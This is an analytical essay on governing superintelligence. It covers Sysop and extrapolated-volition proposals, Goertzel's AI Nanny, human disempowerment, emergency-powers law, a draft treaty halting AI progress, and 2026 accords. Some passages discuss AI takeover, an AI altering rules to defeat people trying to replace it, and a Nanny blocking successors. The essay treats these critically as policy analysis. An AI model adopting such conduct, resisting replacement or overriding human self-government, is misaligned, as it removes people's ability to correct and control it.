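The alternative to a Sysop is a world of many superintelligences, each running its own community by its own rules, as in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Yudkowsky thought Egan had not explained why such a world would be peaceful. In his view, each new superintelligence carries a risk of being dangerous, and sooner or later one will be.

Suppose there are 500 independent communities, each with a 1% chance of becoming an aggressor. The chance that none does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A single Sysop with the same odds would have a 99% chance of being peaceful. If one aggressor is enough to ruin everyone, even a Sysop with a 50% chance of turning out to be a tyrant would be much safer than the 500 communities.

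The 0.7% figure assumes the risks are independent. If all 500 communities copied one design, with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that made every copy aggressive, the chance of no aggressor would be 99%. The real chance would probably be between these two figures, since the communities' builders would share some methods and mistakes.

The argument also assumes that attack is stronger than defence. If an aggressor had only a 1% chance of defeating the others, the chance that nobody succeeded would rise from 0.7% to about 95%. That chance would fall as people founded more communities, reaching about 61% with 5,000. The number of communities therefore still matters, but how well people can defend themselves matters at least as much. Yudkowsky wrote that at the limit of technology the advantage "could go either way". Even in his scenario, the aggressor takes only people whom another superintelligence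 is not already defending.

### Communities that nobody can enter

Yudkowsky thought perfect defences would create a worse problem, because no outsider could intervene in a sealed community. Its freedom to run its own affairs would allow it to keep slaves, and its rulers could create trillions of minds and torture them.

He argues that if attack is stronger than defence, an aggressor eventually wins, and that if defence is stronger, nobody can rescue the captives. But defences might be strong enough to stop one attacker and too weak to stop a large alliance. Suppose the 500 communities are equally strong, and an attacker needs more than ten times the defender's strength. An alliance of 50 could then free the captives in any one community, while at least 11 aggressors would have to combine to conquer anyone. If each community has a 1% chance of becoming an aggressor, there is about a 1.3%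 chance of at least 11 aggressors, and they would also have to trust each other. This arrangement is nearly as safe as a single Sysop with a 1% chance of going bad.

The alliance would still have to find the captives. A prison for digital minds could look like any other computer from the outside, so the alliance would need to inspect everyone's computers. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of intrusion from the Sysop. He expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence even on Earth, partly to stop anyone from creating a mind on a home computer in order to torment it.

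A less intrusive rule would be to ask every mind in private, once a year, whether it wants to leave. This would free people held by force, but if a ruler had created a thousand minds that love serving him, they would all say they want to stay. Whether he has coerced them depends on whether designing someone's wishes is coercion. If it is, the question is then how it differs from raising a child in a strict religion. An AI told to respect what people want can't settle this by asking them, because the complaint is about how they came to want it. Someone would first have to define coercion, and the Sysop would then enforce that definition everywhere.

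### Extrapolating what people want

By 2004, Yudkowsky had become less sure of his definition. He wrote that he used to be the kind of libertarian who would rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but now thought that much of human nature would disappear if people could never affect each other without permission. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he tried to leave such questions to humanity instead of programmers.

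His simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands Fred box A has respected his decision but hasn't given him what he wanted. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence ask the same question about all of humanity, roughly as follows:

1. The AI models the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs, and estimates what each would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.
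2. It takes account of the people they would like to be. Fred may want to kill Steve, but if he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once his hatred faded, his volition does not include the murder.
3. It models how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
4. It keeps track of how far to trust each estimate. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
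5. It looks for wishes on which people strongly agree, and acts on those.
6. It asks whether people would prefer some other procedure, or no such AI at all, and replaces itself accordingly.

Yudkowsky intended the fifth step to weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. He thought a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gave no formula, but suppose the AI scores the strength of each person's preference from 0 to 10 and adds the scores. Sixty people at strength 1 would total 60, while ten at strength 8 would total 80.

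It should also be easier to stop something than to bring it about. Suppose the AI predicts that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. It shouldn't press people to eat cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying all of it. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave the options open. If people's wishes don't form a coherent whole, it should shut down safely instead of imposing an answer.

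He hoped the result would be modest. The AI might set background rules that people would experience like laws of nature, for example, that nobody grows weak and dies of old age. The rules would be few enough for people to learn them all, and they would leave the details of individual lives alone.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He worried that requiring broad compromise would make the starting procedure too hard to improve, and suggested that a strong enough agreement might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. Allowing this would weaken one of the main protections for people who object. He also warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

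Eliezer Yudkowsky kept coherent extrapolated volition as a long-term ideal but later lost confidence in it as a plan. On the website Arbital, he wrote that it was too complicated for the first advanced AI, which should have a more limited task. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called it unworkable on a first try because human values are too complex to get right.

### Consent that nobody gave

When Fred chooses a box, his extrapolated volition is so close to his actual wishes that he would thank anyone who corrected him. The proposal is more troubling when people would object. Yudkowsky thought that between humans an objection settles the matter. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes. People are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering with others for their own good.

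Yudkowsky held a superintelligence to a different standard. He imagined an all-powerful genie that warns Fred his wish will kill him, then grants it because Fred insists. He saw little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

The exemption makes sense if the only reason to ask for consent is that predictions can be wrong. If an AI imposes a change that it expects all eight billion people to accept after a year's thought, and it is right about 99% of them, it still wrongs 80 million people, and a more accurate AI would wrong fewer. But consent seems to matter even when the prediction is right. A man may know for certain that a woman would agree to marry him, but they aren't married until she does, because evidence of what she would say doesn't give him the permission that her consent would.

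A defender can reply that doctors operate on unconscious patients without asking. Yudkowsky likewise described his proposal as emergency first aid for a species that might otherwise die. This is a fair defence of stopping a plague overnight, but a weaker one for a rule about ageing or having children, since a superintelligence could easily ask most people what they want.

People might not get an explanation either. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would hurt humanity if it argued with people or showed its reasoning, because they might consult it instead of working out their own philosophies. He wanted it to "shut up and help". He also denied that it would have any moral authority, so nobody would have a duty to agree with it.

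He expected people to take over eventually. Once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, they could determine the result by direct vote. But the AI's estimate of their volitions would also determine when they had reached that point, with no fixed, independent criterion.

### What a majority could do

Extrapolation would probably remove some disagreements. Yudkowsky pointed out that many disputes rest on errors of fact or impulses people would rather not have. He also thought that love adds up across humanity, while hatreds tend to cancel out, as when two peoples each want the other gone.

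Some people would lose anyway. In one illustration, he imagined the AI was 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. With eight billion people, about 1.6 billion would still disagree after that reflection.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people cared about being good. The other 80% might vote to exclude them from the process, or to make sure they grew up selfish too. The majority might also pass a law letting anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm the voters themselves. He called this "a real possibility". In 2001, he had wanted a Sysop largely to prevent this kind of captivity, which his newer proposal might legalise.

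He nevertheless refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. Choosing the rights himself would impose his opinions on everyone, and he guessed that he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He argued that a collective process could later give individuals absolute rights, but a process that started with those rights could never go back. One of his examples was a six-month-old, who may have no wish to become a human adult. An AI that followed only the infant's own volition might let it develop into something else, whatever its parents wanted.

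The argument from irreversibility also counts against Yudkowsky. If the majority excludes a fifth of humanity in the first round, those people have no vote in the second. A list of ten rights with three mistakes could be less dangerous, especially if later rounds could amend the list but not remove anyone's vote. Yudkowsky would object that programmers had then fixed part of the outcome, but he admitted that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision. Programmers already fix part of the outcome by counting living humans but not chimpanzees, and by making changes easier to block than to bring about.

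Yudkowsky's own safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted future before the AI acted and could only approve or veto it. He would allow the programmers about three attempts in total. The judge's job would be very hard, because Yudkowsky thought any good future would contain something that would horrify people today, just as interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists in 1800. The judge might therefore reject moral progress or, having learned to ignore disgust, approve an atrocity. The judge would also be deciding for billions of people who had not chosen him.

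### Joy, growth and choice

Three months before *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Goertzel criticised an earlier version of the idea, in which an AI would adopt the values people wish they had. Most people seem to think belief in God is good, so he expected that such an AI might share the belief, which he considered harmful. Asking what wiser people would wish doesn't help unless somebody first defines wisdom. Yudkowsky's answer was to start with each person's present idea of wisdom, let a slightly wiser version of that person revise it, and repeat. This way, programmers don't impose a definition, but the revisions may never settle, and people who start with different ideas of wisdom may still disagree at the end.

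Goertzel called his own two options "AI Big Brother" and "AI Buddha". Big Brother, the dictator built for stability, would be somewhat more intelligent than people but would not improve itself. It would stop anyone from developing technology that could destroy humanity. It might scan brains for murderous thoughts or ideas about self-improving AI, and in extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers.

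People under the AI dictator could be very free outside the forbidden subjects. Goertzel imagined small city-states where like-minded people, freed from poverty, lived as they chose and made great progress in mathematics, music and art. Humanity would move on to something more radical only if the AI and the vast majority of people agreed. The dictator would ask for people's actual consent on this one question, while Yudkowsky's AI would not need it.

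Goertzel disliked this option but thought it might be the best one if self-improving AI proved too dangerous. He later developed it into a proposal for an "AI Nanny". He worried most about politics, since a power bloc pursuing its own interests would probably build the dictator.

The Buddha would improve itself without limit and aim to increase happiness, growth and choice together. Goertzel used "growth" to mean an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. The three values can conflict, so the AI would have to weigh them. For example, villagers might want to keep living on a mountain that the AI could turn into computers for new minds. The scores below are invented.

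| | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total | Total if choice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the villagers alone | 6 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Take the mountain | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 20 |

The villagers lose their home if the AI weights joy, growth and choice equally, but keep it if choice counts double. No fixed weight on choice would protect them reliably, though. If the AI adds up joy and growth over everyone affected, enough happy new minds could outweigh a thousand villagers, and the new minds' choices would count too.

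Goertzel considered a version that puts choice first and uses joy and growth only when people's choices conflict. This saves the village only if nobody else wants the mountain. If somebody does, the choices conflict, and the newcomer wins on joy and growth. To be safe, the villagers need a rule about whose mountain it is, like the property shares under the Sysop, because even an AI that ranks choice above everything else has to know which choices belong to whom.

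His own objection to putting choice first was that every mind might decide to live alone in a simulated world and play video games. Their choices would no longer conflict, so joy and growth would never affect the AI's decisions. The AI would let people make themselves unhappy and refuse to grow forever. He preferred to treat choice as one of three values, which would give the AI a reason to intervene.

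Whether the AI should intervene depends on why people stay. If they are addicted, or have forgotten what the outside world is like, they would probably want to leave if they knew more. The AI could then help them because of what they would want, without giving joy or growth any independent weight. If they would stay even after full reflection, the remaining reason to disturb them is that the universe would contain more happiness or more interesting patterns, which seems a poor reason to force anyone out of their home.

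An AI that put choice first could also let people leave whenever they wanted, tell them what they were missing, and ask again every few years. This answers most of Goertzel's worry. It is harder to decide what the AI should do if a woman asks it never to let her leave and never to mention leaving again. If it obeys, she may later change her mind and be trapped, but if it refuses, it overrides a choice that affects only her. Putting choice first does not settle whether her present or her future choice matters more.

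Goertzel specified that the simulated worlds would be fully automated. If the characters in them were conscious, each private world could be another captive community, and the AI would have to inspect it.

He acknowledged that his three values suited modern urban America better than most cultures, and that he was projecting his own society onto the future. He hoped that a broad group of people would choose the guiding principle. As he saw it, the builders of a self-improving AI could lie to people about the risks, persuade them to accept the risks, or go ahead against their will, and he favoured persuasion. People would then have consented to the AI's creation, even if their choices afterwards were only one of three considerations.

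### Whether people would still govern themselves

People can be free in their daily lives and still have no say over the rules, as in a village whose despot is too lazy to interfere. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that even a slave with a kind master is unfree. By that standard, a superintelligence could grant its subjects nearly everything they wished for and still dominate them.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay that readers were already citing in September 2025, takes a more relaxed view of this. It argues that any future humanity has will be under superintelligent governance, whether AIs seize control or people fully succeed in giving them good aims. But those aims could include not coercing people. The essay points out that the laws of physics govern everything people do without coercing them. Under a non-coercive AI, existing people and ways of life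 could continue because they were already there, even if the AI could make something better.

The comparison to laws of nature works for general, unchanging rules, such as the background rules Yudkowsky imagined. It fails for a ruler that reacts to people. Gravity doesn't increase when someone designs a better aeroplane. If citizens organised to replace their AI and it adjusted the rules so that they failed, it would be acting as their opponent. One test of self-government is therefore whether the AI changes its behaviour to defeat peaceful attempts to change the AI.

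*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity would mainly lose resources, not quality of life. It estimates that about four billion galaxies are reachable. If AIs left humanity one galaxy with 100 billion stars and kept the rest, everyone now alive could have 12 stars, but humanity would own only 0.000000025% of the total. People could live very well on that, but they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because they wouldn't have enough matter. They would permanently lose the chance of equal standing with the AIs, though those who only want a good life might not mind.

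Even the good life would depend on the AIs' goodwill. One commenter on the essay calls the arrangement a very fragile equilibrium, because AIs that valued people slightly less would use the resources for something else, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. Another compares the sunlight that Earth needs to a couple of dollars of a billionaire's fortune, and notes that billionaires don't give everyone that much. The essay's author replies that humanity as a whole would be much harder to overlook than any one person, and that philanthropy does exist. That may well be right, but people who live on philanthropy can't force donors to keep giving.

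Today people can insist that rulers respect what they want, partly because rulers need their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose their influence as AI replaces their labour and participation, even if no AI seizes power. A benevolent superintelligence would not need people's labour, so it would listen to them only because of the aims its designers had given it.

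People might also refuse to be governed by an AI, however kind. If most of them would still want to be in charge after full reflection, an AI that correctly extrapolated their volition would have to step down. Yudkowsky's design allows for this by having the AI shut down or replace itself if people would want that. The aggressors and captive communities would then be a danger again. People may want both protection and control, and no procedure for discovering their wishes can guarantee them both.

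A compromise would be an AI that prevents only conquest and captivity and leaves everything else to human governments. Citizens could elect bad parliaments and live with the results. But they might govern themselves in name only if everyone asked the AI how to vote and followed its advice. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to keep its reasoning to itself because he feared something similar. A silent AI would leave people to think for themselves, but they could not check why it had stopped them from doing something. If it explained itself, people could hold it to account more easily, but they could also more easily come to depend on its judgement.

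Someone would also have to decide whether people may repeal the two prohibitions. A majority that could repeal them could legalise slavery, but if nobody could, part of the law would be permanently beyond human control. Democracies already protect some rights from ordinary majorities, but their citizens can amend a constitution, or overthrow it if they must. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so any mistake in its designers' definition of captivity would last as long as the AI did.

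## Designing a temporary governing power

People may want protection during a dangerous transition without accepting a ruler they can never remove. They could create a governing power that must eventually give up its authority. Its designers would have to decide which acts it may forbid, who authorises it, what evidence triggers it, how long it lasts, who can end it early, what individuals can do about a bad decision, and which rights it may never suspend. Every limit protects people from some abuse, but might also keep the governing power from preventing a disaster.

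### Emergency powers in human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, lets a state suspend some of the rights it has promised to respect. Lawyers call this derogation, and Article 4 sets the conditions:

- A public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the state has officially proclaimed it.
- Each measure goes no further than the situation strictly requires, in how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers.
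- The measures do not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.
- They are consistent with the state's other duties under international law.
- The state immediately tells the other parties which rights it has suspended and why, and tells them again when the suspension ends.

Even in an emergency, a state may never suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and medical experiments without consent. Nor may it jail people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract, punish them for something that was legal when they did it, deny that they are persons before the law, or take away their freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

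The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained how it reads these rules in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). It held that courts must still be able to rule promptly on whether a detention is lawful, and that the presumption of innocence always applies. It also thought that some rights are on the protected list because suspending them could never be necessary. Freedom of thought is one of these, so protecting it does not reduce safety. But the ban on experiments without consent might, for example by delaying a vaccine during a plague.

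Privacy, free expression, free assembly and the right to vote are not on the list. A state that met the other conditions could restrict all of them, yet people need these rights to find out that an emergency is over and to say so.

A temporary power can be renewed for decades, as happened in Egypt. The country declared a state of emergency in October 1981, after Islamist militants killed President Anwar Sadat, and ratified the Covenant a few months later. Under the emergency, the police could hold people without charge, and special courts tried civilians. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, had parliament renew the emergency every few years. It lapsed in May 2012, more than 30 years after the assassination and over a year after protesters forced Mubarak out.

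An end date on an emergency power protects people only if the vote to renew it has a real chance of failing. Egypt's state of emergency always had an end date, but this made little difference because Mubarak's party controlled the parliament that voted on renewal, and the government could always point to some militant group. If a power must be renewed every ten years and each vote has a 99% chance of passing, the power has about a 91% chance of surviving the nine votes needed to last a century. If each vote has a 60% chance of passing, that falls to about 1%.

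### What the power may forbid

Limiting the authority to enforcing a short list of forbidden acts guards against it moving from policing dangerous machines to policing its critics. But it also prevents the authority from acting against a danger its founders failed to list.

It is hard to keep the list short, as the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, and they want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform:

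| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer discloses its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. To enforce the ban, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a developer hiding a small cluster would make slow progress.

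Scher and colleagues think limits on computing would soon fail without limits on research. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^19 in ten years, which a single H100 chip could do in about five hours. They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, or that makes cheating on the treaty easier to hide. They guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

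Most people would notice little, since they could keep using existing AI. Researchers would lose the freedom to study and publish what they like, and would face some official scrutiny. Companies would have to show inspectors their code and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The list of forbidden acts could grow, because the treaty's technical body may propose new limits on research. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude spellcheckers.

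A power like this needs a longer list of protected rights than Article 4 provides. At a minimum, it should never be able to punish people for criticising it or campaigning to end it. A computer scientist could then argue in public that the limit of 10^24 is far too low, though she might still have to keep a dangerous method secret. This protection carries a risk, because an honest critic will occasionally reveal something useful to an attacker.

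### Who authorises it, and on what evidence

Requiring several bodies to agree guards against a takeover by one faction, but it also blocks some measures that people need. Suppose each body independently approves a necessary measure 90% of the time and an abusive one 20% of the time. Requiring two bodies to agree would then reduce the chance of approving an abusive measure from 20% to 4%, but it would also reduce the chance of approving a necessary one from 90% to 81%.

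| Who must approve | Necessary measures that pass | Abusive measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two bodies | 81% | 4% |
| All of five bodies | 59% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five bodies | 99% | 6% |

A majority of five looks like the best compromise here, provided the five really are independent.

The draft treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and its decisions would have to be unanimous, so either country could veto them. The more than six billion people in other countries would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI, and they would let the council admit other states.

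Unanimity is slow, so the drafters added an exception. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This restricted how long a mistaken or abusive change could last without the agreement of two governments.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts more weight on speed. It lists qualities that people of many political views should want more than usual during a transition to superintelligence. One is the ability to change constitutions and impose global rules much faster than states can negotiate a treaty. Another is "conditional stabilisation", the ability to take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination. Such measures could include intensive global surveillance or the suppression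 of dangerous knowledge.

This is an argument for having the option ready, not for using it. A later ruler could misuse it, as with a surveillance system built in advance, so it matters a great deal who decides that the condition has been met. A demanding standard of evidence guards against invented emergencies, but proof may then arrive too late. Scher and colleagues would not wait for proof, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. They think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt.

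The evidence required can vary with the measure. A single credible report might be enough to stop one training run for 30 days, while a year-long worldwide halt could require published findings from independent experts. Article 4 similarly requires a state to justify each measure separately, not just point to the emergency.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that AI could undermine authorisation by public vote, because a "super-persuader" might talk almost anyone into almost anything. An authority that controlled the most persuasive AI could win every referendum on its own powers. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. If digital minds could vote, a faction could also copy itself until it had a majority. Splitting one vote between a voter and her copies would prevent that, but some digital citizens would then have less than a full vote.

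### How it ends

A fixed end date guards against an authority that keeps finding reasons to stay in power. But it leaves people less safe if the danger outlasts the date, and it also tells anyone planning a forbidden project how long to wait.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described an AI Nanny, a later version of the AI dictator built for stability. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a large force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease and involuntary death, and preventing technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent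 AI.

Goertzel defended the idea as a way to give people time to work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. He accepted that if they worked it out in 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but said they would be comfortable and would not die in the meantime. He suggested launching the Nanny again if they still had no answer after 200 years.

The handover rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the Nanny's rule will end. It also requires the successor to be more intelligent, but not to be good. Read literally, it would force the Nanny to hand the world to a dangerous AI in the year 200 if no safe one existed. Before then, the Nanny might stop people from building any successor, since a more intelligent AI could threaten its work.

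A more basic objection is that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems it is meant to give people time to solve. Its designers would have to give it goals it reliably pursues, make sure it understands what they meant, and teach it to predict what a majority would oppose. These are also the main difficulties in building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replied that the Nanny would be easier to build because it would not keep rewriting itself, so nobody would have to prove that its goals survive repeated self-improvement.

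That solves only one of the hard problems. Goertzel also expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals that its designers could write down, and he conceded that the job might be harder if they understood little of how the system worked. Scher and colleagues describe present systems as largely opaque, with goals that nobody can set by hand. If that is accurate, current methods are a poor basis for a Nanny, and mistakes would be hard to undo. Goertzel wrote only "Oops" in response to the possibility that someone would find a fatal flaw soon after launch.

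Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity first bring existential risk down to a low level, then spend a long time working out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Ord calls this pause the long reflection. It guards against locking in one generation's moral mistakes, and nobody has to decide in advance what the future should be.

Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. He pointed out that small changes in how people live add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. He argued that preventing them for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He also expected people to get used to a world of endless discussion, and many to come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going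 forever.

Hanson's worry about vetoes applies to any temporary power. When agreement is hard to reach, the default matters more than the voting rule. Suppose 20 groups must all agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that they all agree is about 12%, so the power will probably continue if they must agree to end it, and expire if they must agree to renew it.

The draft treaty uses both defaults. Emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them, but the basic limits stay until the council agrees to relax them, so either government could keep them in place. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and broad agreement that the methods work. These conditions avoid an arbitrary date,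 but somebody has to judge whether they have been met.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* suggests a more modest use of expiry dates. When people must settle something important early, such as who owns resources in space, they can make the commitment explicitly temporary, so that a later generation has to decide again. A temporary commitment doesn't help if somebody seizes power before it expires, which is one reason MacAskill also gives high priority to preventing autocracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend precautions against AI-assisted coups, including sharing powerful systems among several institutions and testing for hidden loyalties.

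Designers also have to decide who can end the power before its time is up. Giving this authority to people who do not depend on the governing power guards against a flaw that appears only after launch. However, an attacker who deceived or bribed them could remove everyone's protection. Requiring three of five people to agree would again be safer than letting one person decide.

### Appeal, exit and a share of the benefits

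A right of appeal protects developers from the authority's mistakes and grudges. It need not reduce safety much, because the authority can keep a suspected training run switched off while a court considers the case. If the court takes six months, the developer loses money, but the delay puts nobody in danger. Handling evidence is harder, since a hearing may reveal how to build the system the authority wants to prevent. Judges could hear that evidence in private, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the developer, although the developer could not then answer all the evidence personally.

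The right to leave usually protects people better than the right to appeal, because they can leave without convincing anyone. A power meant to prevent a global catastrophe can't offer much of this protection, because its rules would fail if a researcher could escape them by moving abroad. She can still be free to change careers, and an authority that closes her field could pay to retrain her.

People who never chose the risk have a claim too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger of creating superintelligence, so they think fairness requires that she share the benefits. They calculate that if the world economy grew about 75-fold, 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. They also argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's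 lives. That preference is a reason to guarantee everyone some power over their own affairs before anyone knows who will win.

Bostrom's open global investment model, described in 2025, would spread the benefits of advanced AI through ownership. Private companies would develop the technology under government rules, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. The model needs no new world authority and uses existing property and company law. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to fear its success or to race against it.

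Open investment is a weak restraint on power. Shareholders may want the company to go faster, and a government could seize it. The girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing unless someone bought shares for her. Open investment could supplement a temporary governing power by giving more people a stake in a good outcome, but it includes no prohibitions and no way to stop in an emergency.

### The arrangements of late 2026

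Governments and companies made several agreements about advanced AI in late 2026, but none created a governing power. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking or help with biological weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors would review the results and make sure problems were fixed. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding".

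The companies then met officials on 3 December and promised to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

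| | Article 4 | AI Nanny | Draft treaty | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The state itself | Whoever builds it | The United States and China, then other states | Each company |
| Trigger | A threat to the life of the nation | A judgement that technology is too dangerous | Agreement that the risk is unacceptable | None |
| End | When the emergency is over | Handover within 200 years | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous | When a company stops complying |
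| Remedy for mistakes | Courts and the UN committee | People can tell it that it has misread its goals | A process for settling disputes between states | Audits and a board committee |

The accord takes almost no freedom from anybody, and it may catch careless mistakes. It does little about a company that understands a risk and decides to take it, because no outsider can order the company to stop.

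The United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said in September would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims include sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American Treasury secretary announced this afterwards, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

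A warning channel could give a future authority better evidence, and the talks involve the two governments that the draft treaty would put in charge. But the talks are still far from the treaty. Trump said in Shenzhen that month that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Some company leaders have called for slower progress. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, companies coordinate how fast they advance, and governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, who could give the public better information than a company's own reports do. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

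Voluntary pacing is easy to end, so it poses little threat to freedom but can't be relied on to prevent catastrophe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### A ten-year licence

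A licensing law would be stronger than the accord and milder than the treaty. Suppose the countries that own nearly all the advanced AI chips pass the same law, which says that for ten years nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without a licence. A joint agency can refuse a licence only for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a serious chance that the model will escape human control. The agency must decide within 60 days and give its reasons, which a court can review. The law then expires unless the legislatures renew it, for at most five years at a time.

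This is closer to an ordinary safety regulation than to emergency rule. The UN Human Rights Committee thinks the limits that the Covenant always allows on rights such as free movement are usually enough, even in a natural disaster. The law doesn't need a power to suspend anyone's rights, so its designers should leave that power out.

#### Renewal

If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for training by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations at the start will take about 4 × 10^23 after five years and 1.7 × 10^21 after ten. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about ten months at the five-year mark and about 30 hours at the ten-year mark. By the time the law comes up for renewal, someone with $500,000 worth of 2025 equipment could build a model over a weekend that once required a licence.

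Legislators could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, but the law would then reach universities, small firms and eventually hobbyists. They could restrict research instead, as the treaty would. Either way, they would be asking for much more power than people had originally accepted. If they renewed the old threshold, they would keep an agency that no longer prevented much. The law should therefore require a review after five years and a separate vote on every lower threshold.

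The agency would also have to show that renewal does more good than harm. Suppose the chance of a permanent catastrophe in the next five years is 2%, and licensing would halve it to 1%. If renewal adds a 0.3% chance that someone uses the agency to establish a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad, renewal is worthwhile. If better defences have already cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.4%, licensing prevents only 0.2 percentage points of risk, less than the 0.3 points renewal adds, and the legislatures should let it expire.

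#### Abuse

An agency head could use licences to punish the government's opponents. Suppose the agency refuses 5% of all applications but has refused 8 of the 20 from companies whose owners support the opposition. If each of those 20 applications had a 5% chance of refusal, the chance of 8 or more refusals would be about three in a million. This would justify asking a court to compare the companies' applications with ones that succeeded, though it would not prove bias, because the companies may have proposed more dangerous models.

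The court should not grant licences itself, because judges are poor at assessing AI models. It could instead cancel the refusals and order different officials to reconsider the applications. This would protect the companies without letting an unsafe model through. Published figures would be essential, since a single company might never discover the pattern of refusals.

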